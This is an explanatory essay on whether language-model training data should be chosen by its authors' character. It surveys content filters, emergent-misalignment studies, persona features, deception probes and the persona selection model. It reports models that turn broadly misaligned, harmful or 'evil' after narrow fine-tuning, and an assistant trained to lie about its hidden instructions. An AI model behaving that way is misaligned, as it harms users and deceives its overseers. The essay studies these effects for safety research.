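# Selecting AI Training Data by Its Authors' Character

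## What it means to select training data by author

Developers choose the text that a large language model learns from, mostly by its content. For example, they may remove a document because it contains pornography or instructions for building a weapon. Selecting by author means choosing documents by who wrote them and what sort of person the writer is. The hope is that a model trained on the work of honest, well-meaning people would pick up some of their values, perhaps even from passages that have nothing to do with morals.

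A swindler who sells fake investments to pensioners might also post a good recipe for lentil soup, while an honest reporter might publish an account of how that kind of fraud works, including the script the callers read out. A content filter set to remove material on fraud would keep the recipe and drop the reporter's account, and an author filter would do the opposite. Most documents are ordinary writing by ordinary people and pass both filters, so the choice between them matters mainly in cases like these.

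*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits every selection method into two parts. A utility function *v*(*x*) gives each document *x* a number, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a decision, such as "keep *x* if *v*(*x*) is above 0.9". In content-level filtering, *v* depends on the words of *x*. In author-level selection, it depends only on the writer, so every text by one person gets the same score. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how giving a group of documents one shared weight leaves the developer with far fewer decisions but no way to single out one document. A pure author filter therefore cannot keep a swindler's soup recipe while dropping the rest of his writing, or drop a decent reporter's one malicious article while keeping the others.

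### Where in training the selection happens

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus, much of which comes from the web. Albalak and colleagues report that Common Crawl, the usual source of web text, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, so any filter at this stage has to use little compute per page.

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often a few thousand examples. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant, including fine-tuning on sample conversations and training on people's preferences or automatic rewards. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models get most of their knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, while developers usually introduce the assistant's identity and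 values only in post-training.

A developer could choose authors at any of these stages. Most experiments use fine-tuning because it costs little, and their results may not carry over to pretraining. The effects of pretraining can also fade during post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on different text about AI systems and found that post-training removed most of the effect on their personality-test scores.

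### Three people in one text

The "author" of a document can mean the actual author, the person or model that produced it. It can also mean the implied author, a term from literary criticism for the kind of writer the text suggests. Both differ from a depicted character, someone the text describes. The soup recipe's actual author is a swindler, but its implied author is a competent home cook. The exposé's actual and implied authors are both honest reporters, and its depicted character is a swindler who is quoted at length.

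Unless someone adds a label describing the author, a model is trained only on the text. If a swindler writes a recipe, for example, the swindler's dishonesty can affect the model only through something in the recipe, either a hint that a careful reader could notice or a statistical trace that no reader would. Characters depicted in a text can affect the model by a much more obvious route. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant fine-tuned on third-person stories about humans can take on the characters' traits.

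A text can contain voices other than its author's. *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark rather than a training corpus, started from the public-domain writings of five modern Chinese prose writers. It used a language model to keep only nonfiction that mostly expressed the author's own viewpoint, rather than quotation, editorial framing or fictional narration. It also dropped anything under 800 characters, which left 860 documents. Anyone selecting texts by author for the author's values would probably need a similar viewpoint filter, which means judging the content of each text.

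### What "character" could mean

"Character" also has several meanings. It may mean the intention behind one text. The swindler wanted people to enjoy their soup when he wrote down the recipe, so selection by intention would keep it. Character may also mean a lasting disposition, in which case the swindler is dishonest whatever he writes and the recipe would be dropped. Or it may mean a reputation or credential that stands in for either of these. The swindler may have had an excellent reputation until his arrest, so whether the recipe is kept would depend on when his reputation is assessed.

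Only reputation is easy to look up, and developers already use something like it. Albalak and colleagues note that "high-quality" data commonly means text that humans wrote and probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles. A typical quality filter is a classifier trained to tell such sources from ordinary web pages. It scores text by its resemblance to writing from institutions with editors, and such filters have social biases. An editor's approval is also weak evidence of an author's good will, since many unpleasant people have published books.

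### A content-level filter at work

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a content-level filter from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The filter was meant to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

They first needed a way to score documents for harmfulness, and they tried six:

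- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text;
- a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written "constitution" of what to flag;
- two versions of a "canary" model specialised in harmful text, one fine-tuned on it and one shown examples in its prompt. A document counts as harmful if the canary predicts it much better than an ordinary model does;
- a very cheap classifier that looks at words and word pairs;
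- a plain search for the names of dangerous things, scored by how densely they occur.

No labelled documents existed for testing the classifiers, so the researchers had Claude write them. Claude answered chemistry and biology exam questions to produce the harmless documents. For the harmful ones, a version of Claude without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On this set, the prompted Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful documents caught; 1 is perfect.) Sonnet cost too much to run over a whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model to scan it.

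Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. At the threshold they highlight, 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the one-third reduction they report. Scores on the tests of harmless ability did not drop significantly at that threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

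The drop is real but small in absolute terms, and the model was medium-sized and had little knowledge of weapons to begin with. The researchers also leave open how much of the lost knowledge later fine-tuning could restore. Adding the prompted Sonnet as a second check made the filter worse, and the weapons score rose slightly, even though Sonnet had ranked first on the synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier meant to tell honest writers from dishonest ones could easily fail in the same way if it were tested on synthetic examples.

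The filter ignored who wrote a text, so descriptions of the same process by a safety inspector and a terrorist would get roughly the same score. It also targeted knowledge, and a model that has not read a fact is less likely to know it. It is much less clear that removing text changes a model's values in this way. An older blog post, *Filtering vs finetuning*, used the example of racist writing and predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because they would infer the intent behind a racist essay even if they had not seen similar intents in pretraining.

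### Selection by website and community

The common practice closest to selecting data by author is selecting it by website. RefinedWeb, a large open corpus, excludes pages from blocklisted domains. In Xu and colleagues' classification of rule-based filters, this is the only rule that needs just metadata, not the text. Developers also choose what share of the data comes from each source. Albalak and colleagues report that the Pile, another open corpus, is 24% web pages, 9% Wikipedia and 4% code from GitHub.

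These choices depend on where text comes from, not on its authors' virtue. Blocklists mostly target adult material, and developers set source weights to improve performance. A website is also a poor proxy for an author, since thousands of people may write on one site and one person may write on dozens. Choosing by community is a little closer to choosing by author, because members share at least some of their outlook.

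### How researchers score a change in values

To find out whether a dataset has changed a model's values, much of the relevant work uses a measurement developed for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 in a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, set out the standard protocol for measuring misalignment. They put eight open-ended questions to the fine-tuned model and sample 30 answers to each, 240 in all. A second language model judges each answer, giving it one score from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and another for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The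 coherence condition excludes gibberish, which fine-tuning can produce and which isn't evidence of bad values. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that meet both conditions. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, their models had rates between 17% and 35%. After fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields, the rate never rose above 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

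*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer only if it also falls outside the topic of the fine-tuning data. One of the eight questions is about making a quick buck, and a model trained on reckless financial advice will answer it recklessly without any broader change.

In a study by Afonin and colleagues, cited by Vetter and colleagues, two human annotators agreed with a judge of this kind 91% and 93% of the time on whether an answer was aligned or misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, are more sceptical of misalignment rates measured this way. When they rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules at the thresholds, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found that fine-tuning a model on harmless but odd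 material produced misalignment rates of 5.9% among coherent answers for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for scatological text. Sampling adds further noise: with 240 independent answers, a true rate of 10% can easily come out as 7% or 13%. A rate of 25% against a control near zero is therefore meaningful, but a rate of 5%, or a gap of a few points between studies with different judges, may mean very little.

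### Persona features and steering

A persona is a consistent set of traits, beliefs and manners that a model can simulate. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that models learn many personas in pretraining, and that narrow fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens an unpleasant one.

The evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break this activity into many separate features, each with its own direction. A persona feature tracks a character trait. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of that feature's direction to the activity while the model runs. If *h* is the activity at some layer and *d* is the feature's direction, the steered activity is *h* + *αd*. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative *α* weakens it.

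In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o and found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest one "toxic persona". Vetter and colleagues later amplified a similar feature in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and got a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Turning the feature down in the version fine-tuned on medical advice cut the rate from 35% to about 5%. They also tested randomly chosen features from the same pool in three other models, and these had almost no effect.

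The pretraining text that most strongly activates the toxic persona feature is mainly speech by morally questionable characters. The people who wrote these characters' lines may have been blameless.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to compare matched models trained on text by authors judged more and less virtuous. The closest is probably *CommunityLM* (2022), which fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) recounts that the researchers prompted both models for opinions on 16 public figures and 14 groups from a 2020 survey of 3,080 American adults. The Democratic model's responses described Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease official, as a "hero", while the Republican model's described him as a "liar" and a "joke". Selecting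 by author clearly changed the model, but selecting by content would have done much the same, because partisans tweet partisan opinions.

Some related studies vary features of the training data other than its authors' character. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, trained models on 100,000 dialogues designed to reflect how people with different personality traits express themselves, and the models' scores on personality questionnaires shifted accordingly. These traits differ from virtue, since a charming but dishonest person might score high on agreeableness. In *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), continued pretraining on text from different fields also shifted personality scores. The researchers looked for the cause in surface features of the language, such as the share of sentences phrased as commands, rather than in who wrote it.

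The missing experiment would compare models trained on texts by two groups of authors, one judged to have better character than the other. Independent raters would make that judgment from evidence other than the training texts. The two sets of texts would have to match in topic, style, length and content-filter score. The models would be trained from scratch on equal amounts of data, as in Chen and colleagues' pairs, and then go through identical post-training, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Matching the texts would be the hardest part. A recipe by a dishonest author, for example, would need a similar recipe by an honest one, but the more alike the two recipes are, the fewer differences remain through which their authors' character could affect the model.

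## The view that only the text matters

The view that only the text matters holds that developers should choose training texts without considering who wrote them. It starts from the fact that if an honest cook and a swindler wrote the same soup recipe, word for word, a language model could not learn anything different from the two copies.

Training software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model tries to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the model's error, or loss, is

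*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *p*_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each training step changes *θ* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula doesn't include the author's name, history or motives, so two identical texts, given to the same model at the same point in training, produce the same change whoever wrote them.

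The surrounding context has to be identical too. In fine-tuning, developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's answer, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) do in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, but the user's question is still part of the model's input. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as teaching material. Without the teaching frame, the step pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers in 69% of the groups of test prompts. The difference was small, about 7% of the push shared by both versions. These results are consistent with the text-only view, because the frame is also text.

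The training method matters as well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned models on unsafe medical advice and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice about medicine and about do-it-yourself jobs. After a standard statistical transformation of both rates, unsafe do-it-yourself advice rose almost linearly with unsafe medical advice. The slope was 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers of the network and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. The same text can therefore have wider or narrower effects depending on which layers are trained. The text-only view claims only that the author adds nothing once the text, context and training method are fixed.

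On this view, an author's character can affect a model only through what the author writes. Honest and dishonest people tend to write different things, so choosing authors by character changes which texts are in the corpus.

### An author filter as a content filter

Bayes' rule makes this precise. The derivation below comes from no published paper, but it needs only elementary probability. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of the unfiltered corpus made up of text *x*, and let P(good author | *x*) be the probability that a good author wrote it, given everything in the text. Then

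*p*(*x* | good author) = *p*(*x*) · P(good author | *x*) / P(good author)

The left side describes the corpus that a perfect author filter would leave. On the right, P(good author) is the same for every text, so it only rescales the total. Only P(good author | *x*) changes the relative frequency of texts, and it depends on the text alone. A filter that kept each text with probability P(good author | *x*), without using bylines, would therefore leave the same mix on average.

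Imagine 10,000 texts about personal finance, 7,000 by honest authors and 3,000 by manipulative ones. They come in three kinds.

| Kind of text | Honest authors | Manipulative authors | Total | Share by honest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative pitches | 70 (1%) | 600 (20%) | 670 | 10.4% |
| Neutral guides | 5,530 (79%) | 2,340 (78%) | 7,870 | 70.3% |
| Candid accounts of mistakes | 1,400 (20%) | 60 (2%) | 1,460 | 95.9% |
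| All texts | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 70.0% |

A content filter that removes every pitch leaves 9,330 texts, of which 15.6% are candid accounts, hardly more than the 14.6% in the unfiltered corpus. Keeping only the honest authors leaves 7,000 texts, of which 20% are candid, although 70 pitches also remain. Filtering by author therefore raises the share of candid texts more than the obvious content filter does, without anyone having to think of selecting for candour.

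But a less obvious content filter can produce the same mix. If it keeps each pitch with a probability of 10.4%, each guide with 70.3% and each candid account with 95.9%, it will on average leave the same 70 pitches, 5,530 guides and 1,400 candid accounts. About 1,764 of these texts, a quarter of the total, will be by manipulative authors. On the text-only view this does not matter, because neutral guides are equally good whoever wrote them.

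A content filter can also do better than the author filter. Suppose it removes every pitch and keeps every candid account and 74.2% of the guides. That leaves about 7,300 texts, more than the author filter leaves, with the same share of candid accounts (20%) and no pitches. No author filter could produce this result, though every perfect author filter has a matching content filter.

Knowing about authors is still useful for building such a filter. The natural way to get the percentages in the last column is to take a sample of texts and judge their authors. A classifier could then score anonymous writing.

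### Where the equivalence stops helping

The two filters match only on average, and in a small dataset the result can be far from the average. With 10,000 texts, the content filter will usually keep between 54 and 86 pitches. In a fine-tuning set of 100 texts containing seven pitches, it will keep none of them about 46% of the time and two or more about 16% of the time. Which texts the filter keeps can also matter a great deal. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of up to 60% after training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset, and only 20% with a different 5%. Random subsets would probably differ less than these deliberately selected ones.

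The equivalence also fails when a model reads several texts by one author together. Suppose a web page holds two guides by the same person. An author filter keeps or drops the whole page, and it keeps about 71% of such pages. A content filter that judges each guide separately keeps both guides only 49% of the time. Two texts also provide more evidence about a writer than one. The chance that an author is honest is 10.4% given one pitch but only 0.6% given two, assuming that each author's texts vary independently. A developer can restore the equivalence by scoring the whole page as one text, if the classifier can handle long pages.

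Labels also change the calculation. If a developer adds "written by a convicted fraudster" above a soup recipe, the model trains on words that a filter applied to the recipe alone would miss. Bayes' rule still applies, but *x* must include the label.

A harder problem is that P(good author | *x*) depends on every detail of a text, while a real classifier detects only some of them. The classifier in the example recognises three kinds of text and treats all guides alike. It keeps about 1,644 guides by manipulative authors, which are harmless only if they are interchangeable with those by honest authors. If they differ in some faint way that the model can learn but the classifier cannot detect, the author filter removes something that the content filter leaves in. The main reason to take this possibility seriously is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data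 with no visible connection to that trait.

### Misalignment as ordinary generalisation

Bayes' rule describes what is in a corpus, not what a model will learn from it. Emergent misalignment seems to suggest that a model infers what sort of person would write the harmful answers it is trained on, then behaves like that person. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), at the University of Chicago, argue against this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They do not discuss choosing data by author, but if harmful behaviour spreads according to how closely a new prompt resembles the training data, there is less need to refer to an author to explain it.

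The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The study covers 12 of the 24 possible combinations of model and dataset. To test the models, they sampled 2,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 to which a small model, instructed to be evil, gave a clearly harmful answer.

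Before any harmful training, they ran each original model on the training prompts and the test prompts and recorded its internal activity at a middle layer. They then measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data:

*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *μ*)

where *h*(*x*) is the activity on prompt *x*, *μ* is the average activity on the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. After fine-tuning, another model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for evilness. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. The mean rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over the 12 settings, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. For the same models before the harmful training it was −0.07.

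The original model's activity predicts well where misalignment will appear. The correlation would be weaker for single prompts, since averaging over 20 removes much of the noise. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, so distance may partly reflect how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer. That explanation does not work for insecure code, where the researchers found no link between closeness and open-endedness. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.60).

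Li and colleagues then changed the format of some datasets while keeping the content. For example, they turned a stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into a Python function that returned the same sentence. Data written as advice or chat caused more misalignment than data written as code, and changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The same person's bad advice could therefore do twice the damage in one format as in another, and an author filter doesn't account for format.

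A comparison of good and bad authors can also mislead if it ignores length, because an effect of shorter text might look like an effect of good character. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the effect.

### The case against an evil persona

Earlier researchers had found that models trained on different harmful datasets share an internal "misalignment direction", which suggests that the datasets all strengthen one bad persona. Li and colleagues found this only for datasets in similar formats. In the model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misalignment rate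 from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. That increase is hard to explain if both datasets strengthened the same persona.

They also compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models merely told to be evil, or shown eight examples of evil answers. On the full set of 2,000 prompts, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the evil instruction and +0.43 with the examples. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from taking on an evil persona. But this is weak evidence for a fundamental difference, because there were only four models and their results varied widely. Under the evil instruction, Olmo's correlation was −0.66, almost the same as its −0.65 after fine-tuning, while Gemma's was +0.69.

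Distance does not explain everything either. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of a question, the evilness of the answers varied by an average of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance hardly predicted these changes. A direction fitted to the misaligned models' evilness scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Both views have trouble explaining this result, since a random token should not change a person's character or the meaning of a question.

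### What would count as evidence

Gupta and colleagues, whose doubts about misalignment rates came up earlier, ask for stronger evidence whenever researchers describe models in human terms. They do not reject such descriptions, but they want each claim matched to the right kind of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence shows that a model produces certain outputs at a certain rate.
- Functional evidence shows that these outputs reliably have some harmful effect.
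- Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires interventions and tests of rival explanations.

Gupta and colleagues argue that readers often take papers to have established a cause when the papers have mainly shown a behaviour. For example, a paper might show that a model gives harmful answers after training on malicious text without showing that it does so because it has adopted the malicious author's character.

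Many experiments also lack controls for more mundane explanations. Fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities or weaken its earlier safety training without giving it a new persona. One study used harmless aesthetic and scatological material and produced misalignment comparable to the 4% that another study got from insecure code. The study notes that this does not show which explanation is right. A malicious author seems unnecessary, though scatological writing still suggests an author with some kind of character.

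In another experiment, they tested two probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activity) that other researchers had built to detect deception. The probes gave false alarms in 87% to 100% of cases when the model was openly sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. A filter that tries to infer authors' intentions from their text could make the same mistake and flag an honest reporter who quotes a fraudster's script.

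One objection is that waiting for rigorous evidence could be dangerous if the risks are catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring, but that researchers should not present it as conclusive.

### How persona researchers can reply

Persona researchers do have causal evidence. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues changed misalignment rates by turning single persona features up or down. Nadaf went further in separating the speaker from the text, by having a model read the same response once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Blocking the directions found from these differences throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking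 random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. But Nadaf tested only one model, and the drop to zero is less impressive than it looks because the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data.

The distance result also has a persona explanation, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had proposed some months earlier in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. On this account,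 distance predicts when the bad persona will appear. The reply is reasonable, but a persona that appears only on prompts close to its training data is much harder to tell apart from ordinary generalisation.

Other results complicate the question without settling it. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that training on answers written in an "evil" character misaligned models far more than training on merely incorrect advice. This result is compatible with the text-only view, because the evil answers were different texts. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens some features, and that strengthening some of these can realign the model. Losing a good persona may therefore matter as well as gaining a bad one.

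Persona researchers can accept that identical texts in identical contexts teach a model the same thing. In the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), for instance, the effect of training on an answer depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and the language model can infer this only from the text. If they are right, developers should score each text for the kind of person it suggests, and a content filter could do so without identifying the writer. The actual author would matter only through signs of character in the text that the filter misses.

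It is not yet clear which features of a text such a filter should score. Domingues and colleagues, who tested eight models on 13 harmful datasets, say the cause of emergent misalignment is contested. Their matched controls, trained on the same prompts with good answers, showed almost no misalignment, so the prompts and fine-tuning were not enough to cause it. But the studies behind the rival explanations used different data, models and training methods, and Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test those explanations against one another.

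## The view that models learn the author they infer

On this view, training a model on a text makes the model more like the sort of person who would write that text. Developers should therefore choose texts by their implied author, who may be quite unlike the actual one.

The argument starts with what predicting text requires. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines a writer starting a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Grammar and general knowledge are little help in predicting how the sentence ends, because hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient. A good prediction depends on guessing what else such a writer believes.

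Andreas claims that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. Andreas also claims that this representation affects what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what the person writes. Neither claim requires the model to have a single set of beliefs of its own. Writers on the web contradict one another, but most documents are fairly coherent because one person wrote them for one purpose.

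To illustrate this, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes one set of statements, another believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without telling it who wrote what. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of its output fitted that type.

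The evidence from real models was patchier in 2022. Andreas recounts an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of a model's answers were true with an ordinary prompt, compared with 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the test questions. The model evidently had some true answers available and gave them more often when the supposed speaker was likely to know them, but 42% of its answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

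All of this concerns how a model processes the text it is given. A further argument is needed to show that training on a text makes the model more likely to behave like the writer afterwards.

### Training examples as evidence

That argument treats each training example as evidence about a character. For two possible personas *A* and *B* and a training example *x*, Bayes' rule gives

P(*A* | *x*) / P(*B* | *x*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] · [P(*x* | *A*) / P(*x* | *B*)]

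The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how plausible *A* was relative to *B* before the example. The second is the probability that *A* would produce the example divided by the probability that *B* would. If a swindler and an honest cook are equally likely to write a soup recipe, the second factor is 1 and the recipe doesn't change the odds.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on financial tips, and the assistant might be a careful adviser, a careless one or a swindler. For illustration, assume prior odds of 1,000 to 50 to 1. The careful adviser gives a bad tip 0.1% of the time and the careless one 20%. The swindler does so only 50% of the time, because he needs some good tips to keep clients' trust.

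| Tips in the training data | Careful adviser | Careless adviser | Swindler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 bad | 8.7% | 87.0% | 4.3% |
| 5 bad | under 0.1% | 33.9% | 66.1% |
| 10 bad | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 bad, 8 good | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.3% |

An adviser who gives one bad tip is more likely to be careless than a swindler, because careless advisers are much more common. But each bad tip multiplies the odds that the adviser is a swindler rather than careless by 2.5, and after five bad tips, a swindler is more likely.

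This helps answer an objection to explaining emergent misalignment this way, which is that most people who write insecure code or give bad medical advice mean no harm. Those people also get things right much of the time, whereas the usual fine-tuning datasets contain only bad answers. A long, unbroken run of bad answers is better evidence of malice than any one of them.

This flexibility is also a weakness. If the fine-tuned models had turned out merely careless, a supporter could have explained this by pointing to how common carelessness is. In a fair test, researchers would estimate the odds before training and use them to predict the result.

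The arithmetic is also only a loose guide to what training does. A model that applied Bayes' rule exactly to 6,000 bad answers would be almost certain which character it was playing. But the models that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful advice gave misaligned answers only 17% to 35% of the time. Either training shifts the odds much less than Bayes' rule would, or the favoured character misbehaves only some of the time.

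### Truthfulness as a trait of groups

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, used an early form of this idea to explain how a model could tell true statements from false ones without labels. They hypothesized that accurate sources on the web, though none is right about everything, share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can learn them as a group. The model can then predict that a writer who sounds like the group will be right about other things too.

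They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chat model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary question-answering data did not raise it, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

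These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On a separate set of common misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers clearly lowered it, to 31%.

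Joshi and colleagues built an artificial corpus of equations to see what in the training data could produce a general trait of truthfulness. Each equation included its author's name, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on equations by seven authors. Three used all four operators, and the other four used only three. The researchers then tested what the network predicted when one of those four authors used the missing operator.

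In one version of the corpus, two of the three fully observed authors were almost always truthful and the third almost never was. The network then predicted true answers on the missing operator for truthful authors and false answers for untruthful ones. In the other version, each fully observed author was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between authors. The corpus still contained true answers for every operator, but the network's predictions followed no clear pattern. It even tended to predict false answers for the most truthful of the four test authors.

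If real text works like this, a corpus needs both true statements and authors who are each truthful about many subjects to teach truthfulness as a general trait. This would favour choosing authors, because a content filter might collect its true statements from writers who are each reliable on only one subject. But the network was given the author of each equation. When web pages carry no names, a model has to link an author's texts through style and opinion, which is much harder.

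The experiments also measure accuracy, not honesty. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts believe, so a kind person who sincerely believes a health myth counts as untruthful.

Joshi and colleagues also found both the true and the false answer in the small network's activity, whichever author was supposed to be speaking. The network seems to compute both and then output one. If large models do the same, fine-tuning may work so quickly because it only has to change which answer they output. This would fit the finding that fine-tuning Alpaca on 20% of the TruthfulQA data worked as well as using 80%.

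### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed these ideas, which they said were not new, into a general account of AI assistants. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. It also acquires hypotheses about "the Assistant", the character that answers users in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training strengthens the hypotheses that predict the answers in the training data and weakens the rest. A range of possible Assistants remains after post-training, and the conversation narrows it further.

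On this account, choosing authors would have different effects in post-training and pretraining. In post-training, texts written in the Assistant's voice are direct evidence about the Assistant. In pretraining, the choice of authors mostly affects which characters the model can simulate and the prior odds of each. Suppose a developer removed enough swindlers' writing to cut the swindler's prior odds to a tenth of their value in the example above. The swindler's share would then be 16% instead of 66% after five bad tips, but still 95% after ten. Careful selection in pretraining might therefore protect against a few bad examples later on, but not against a long run of them.

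The account can also help developers choose individual training answers. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its hidden instructions private. Training it to say "I don't know" when asked about them would keep them private, but that answer is a lie, so it is evidence that the Assistant is a liar. Marks and colleagues recommend something closer to "I can't say".

They list several things that the persona selection model does not claim:

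- It does not claim that post-training teaches nothing new. No persona from pretraining knows how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, for example.
- It does not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character. A prompt containing many examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests can bring out a version that agrees to everything.
- It does not claim that models always stay in character.
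- It does not claim that the simulation is accurate. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" is probably reaching the limits of its own abilities, not portraying an Assistant who can't count.
- It does not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI system does.

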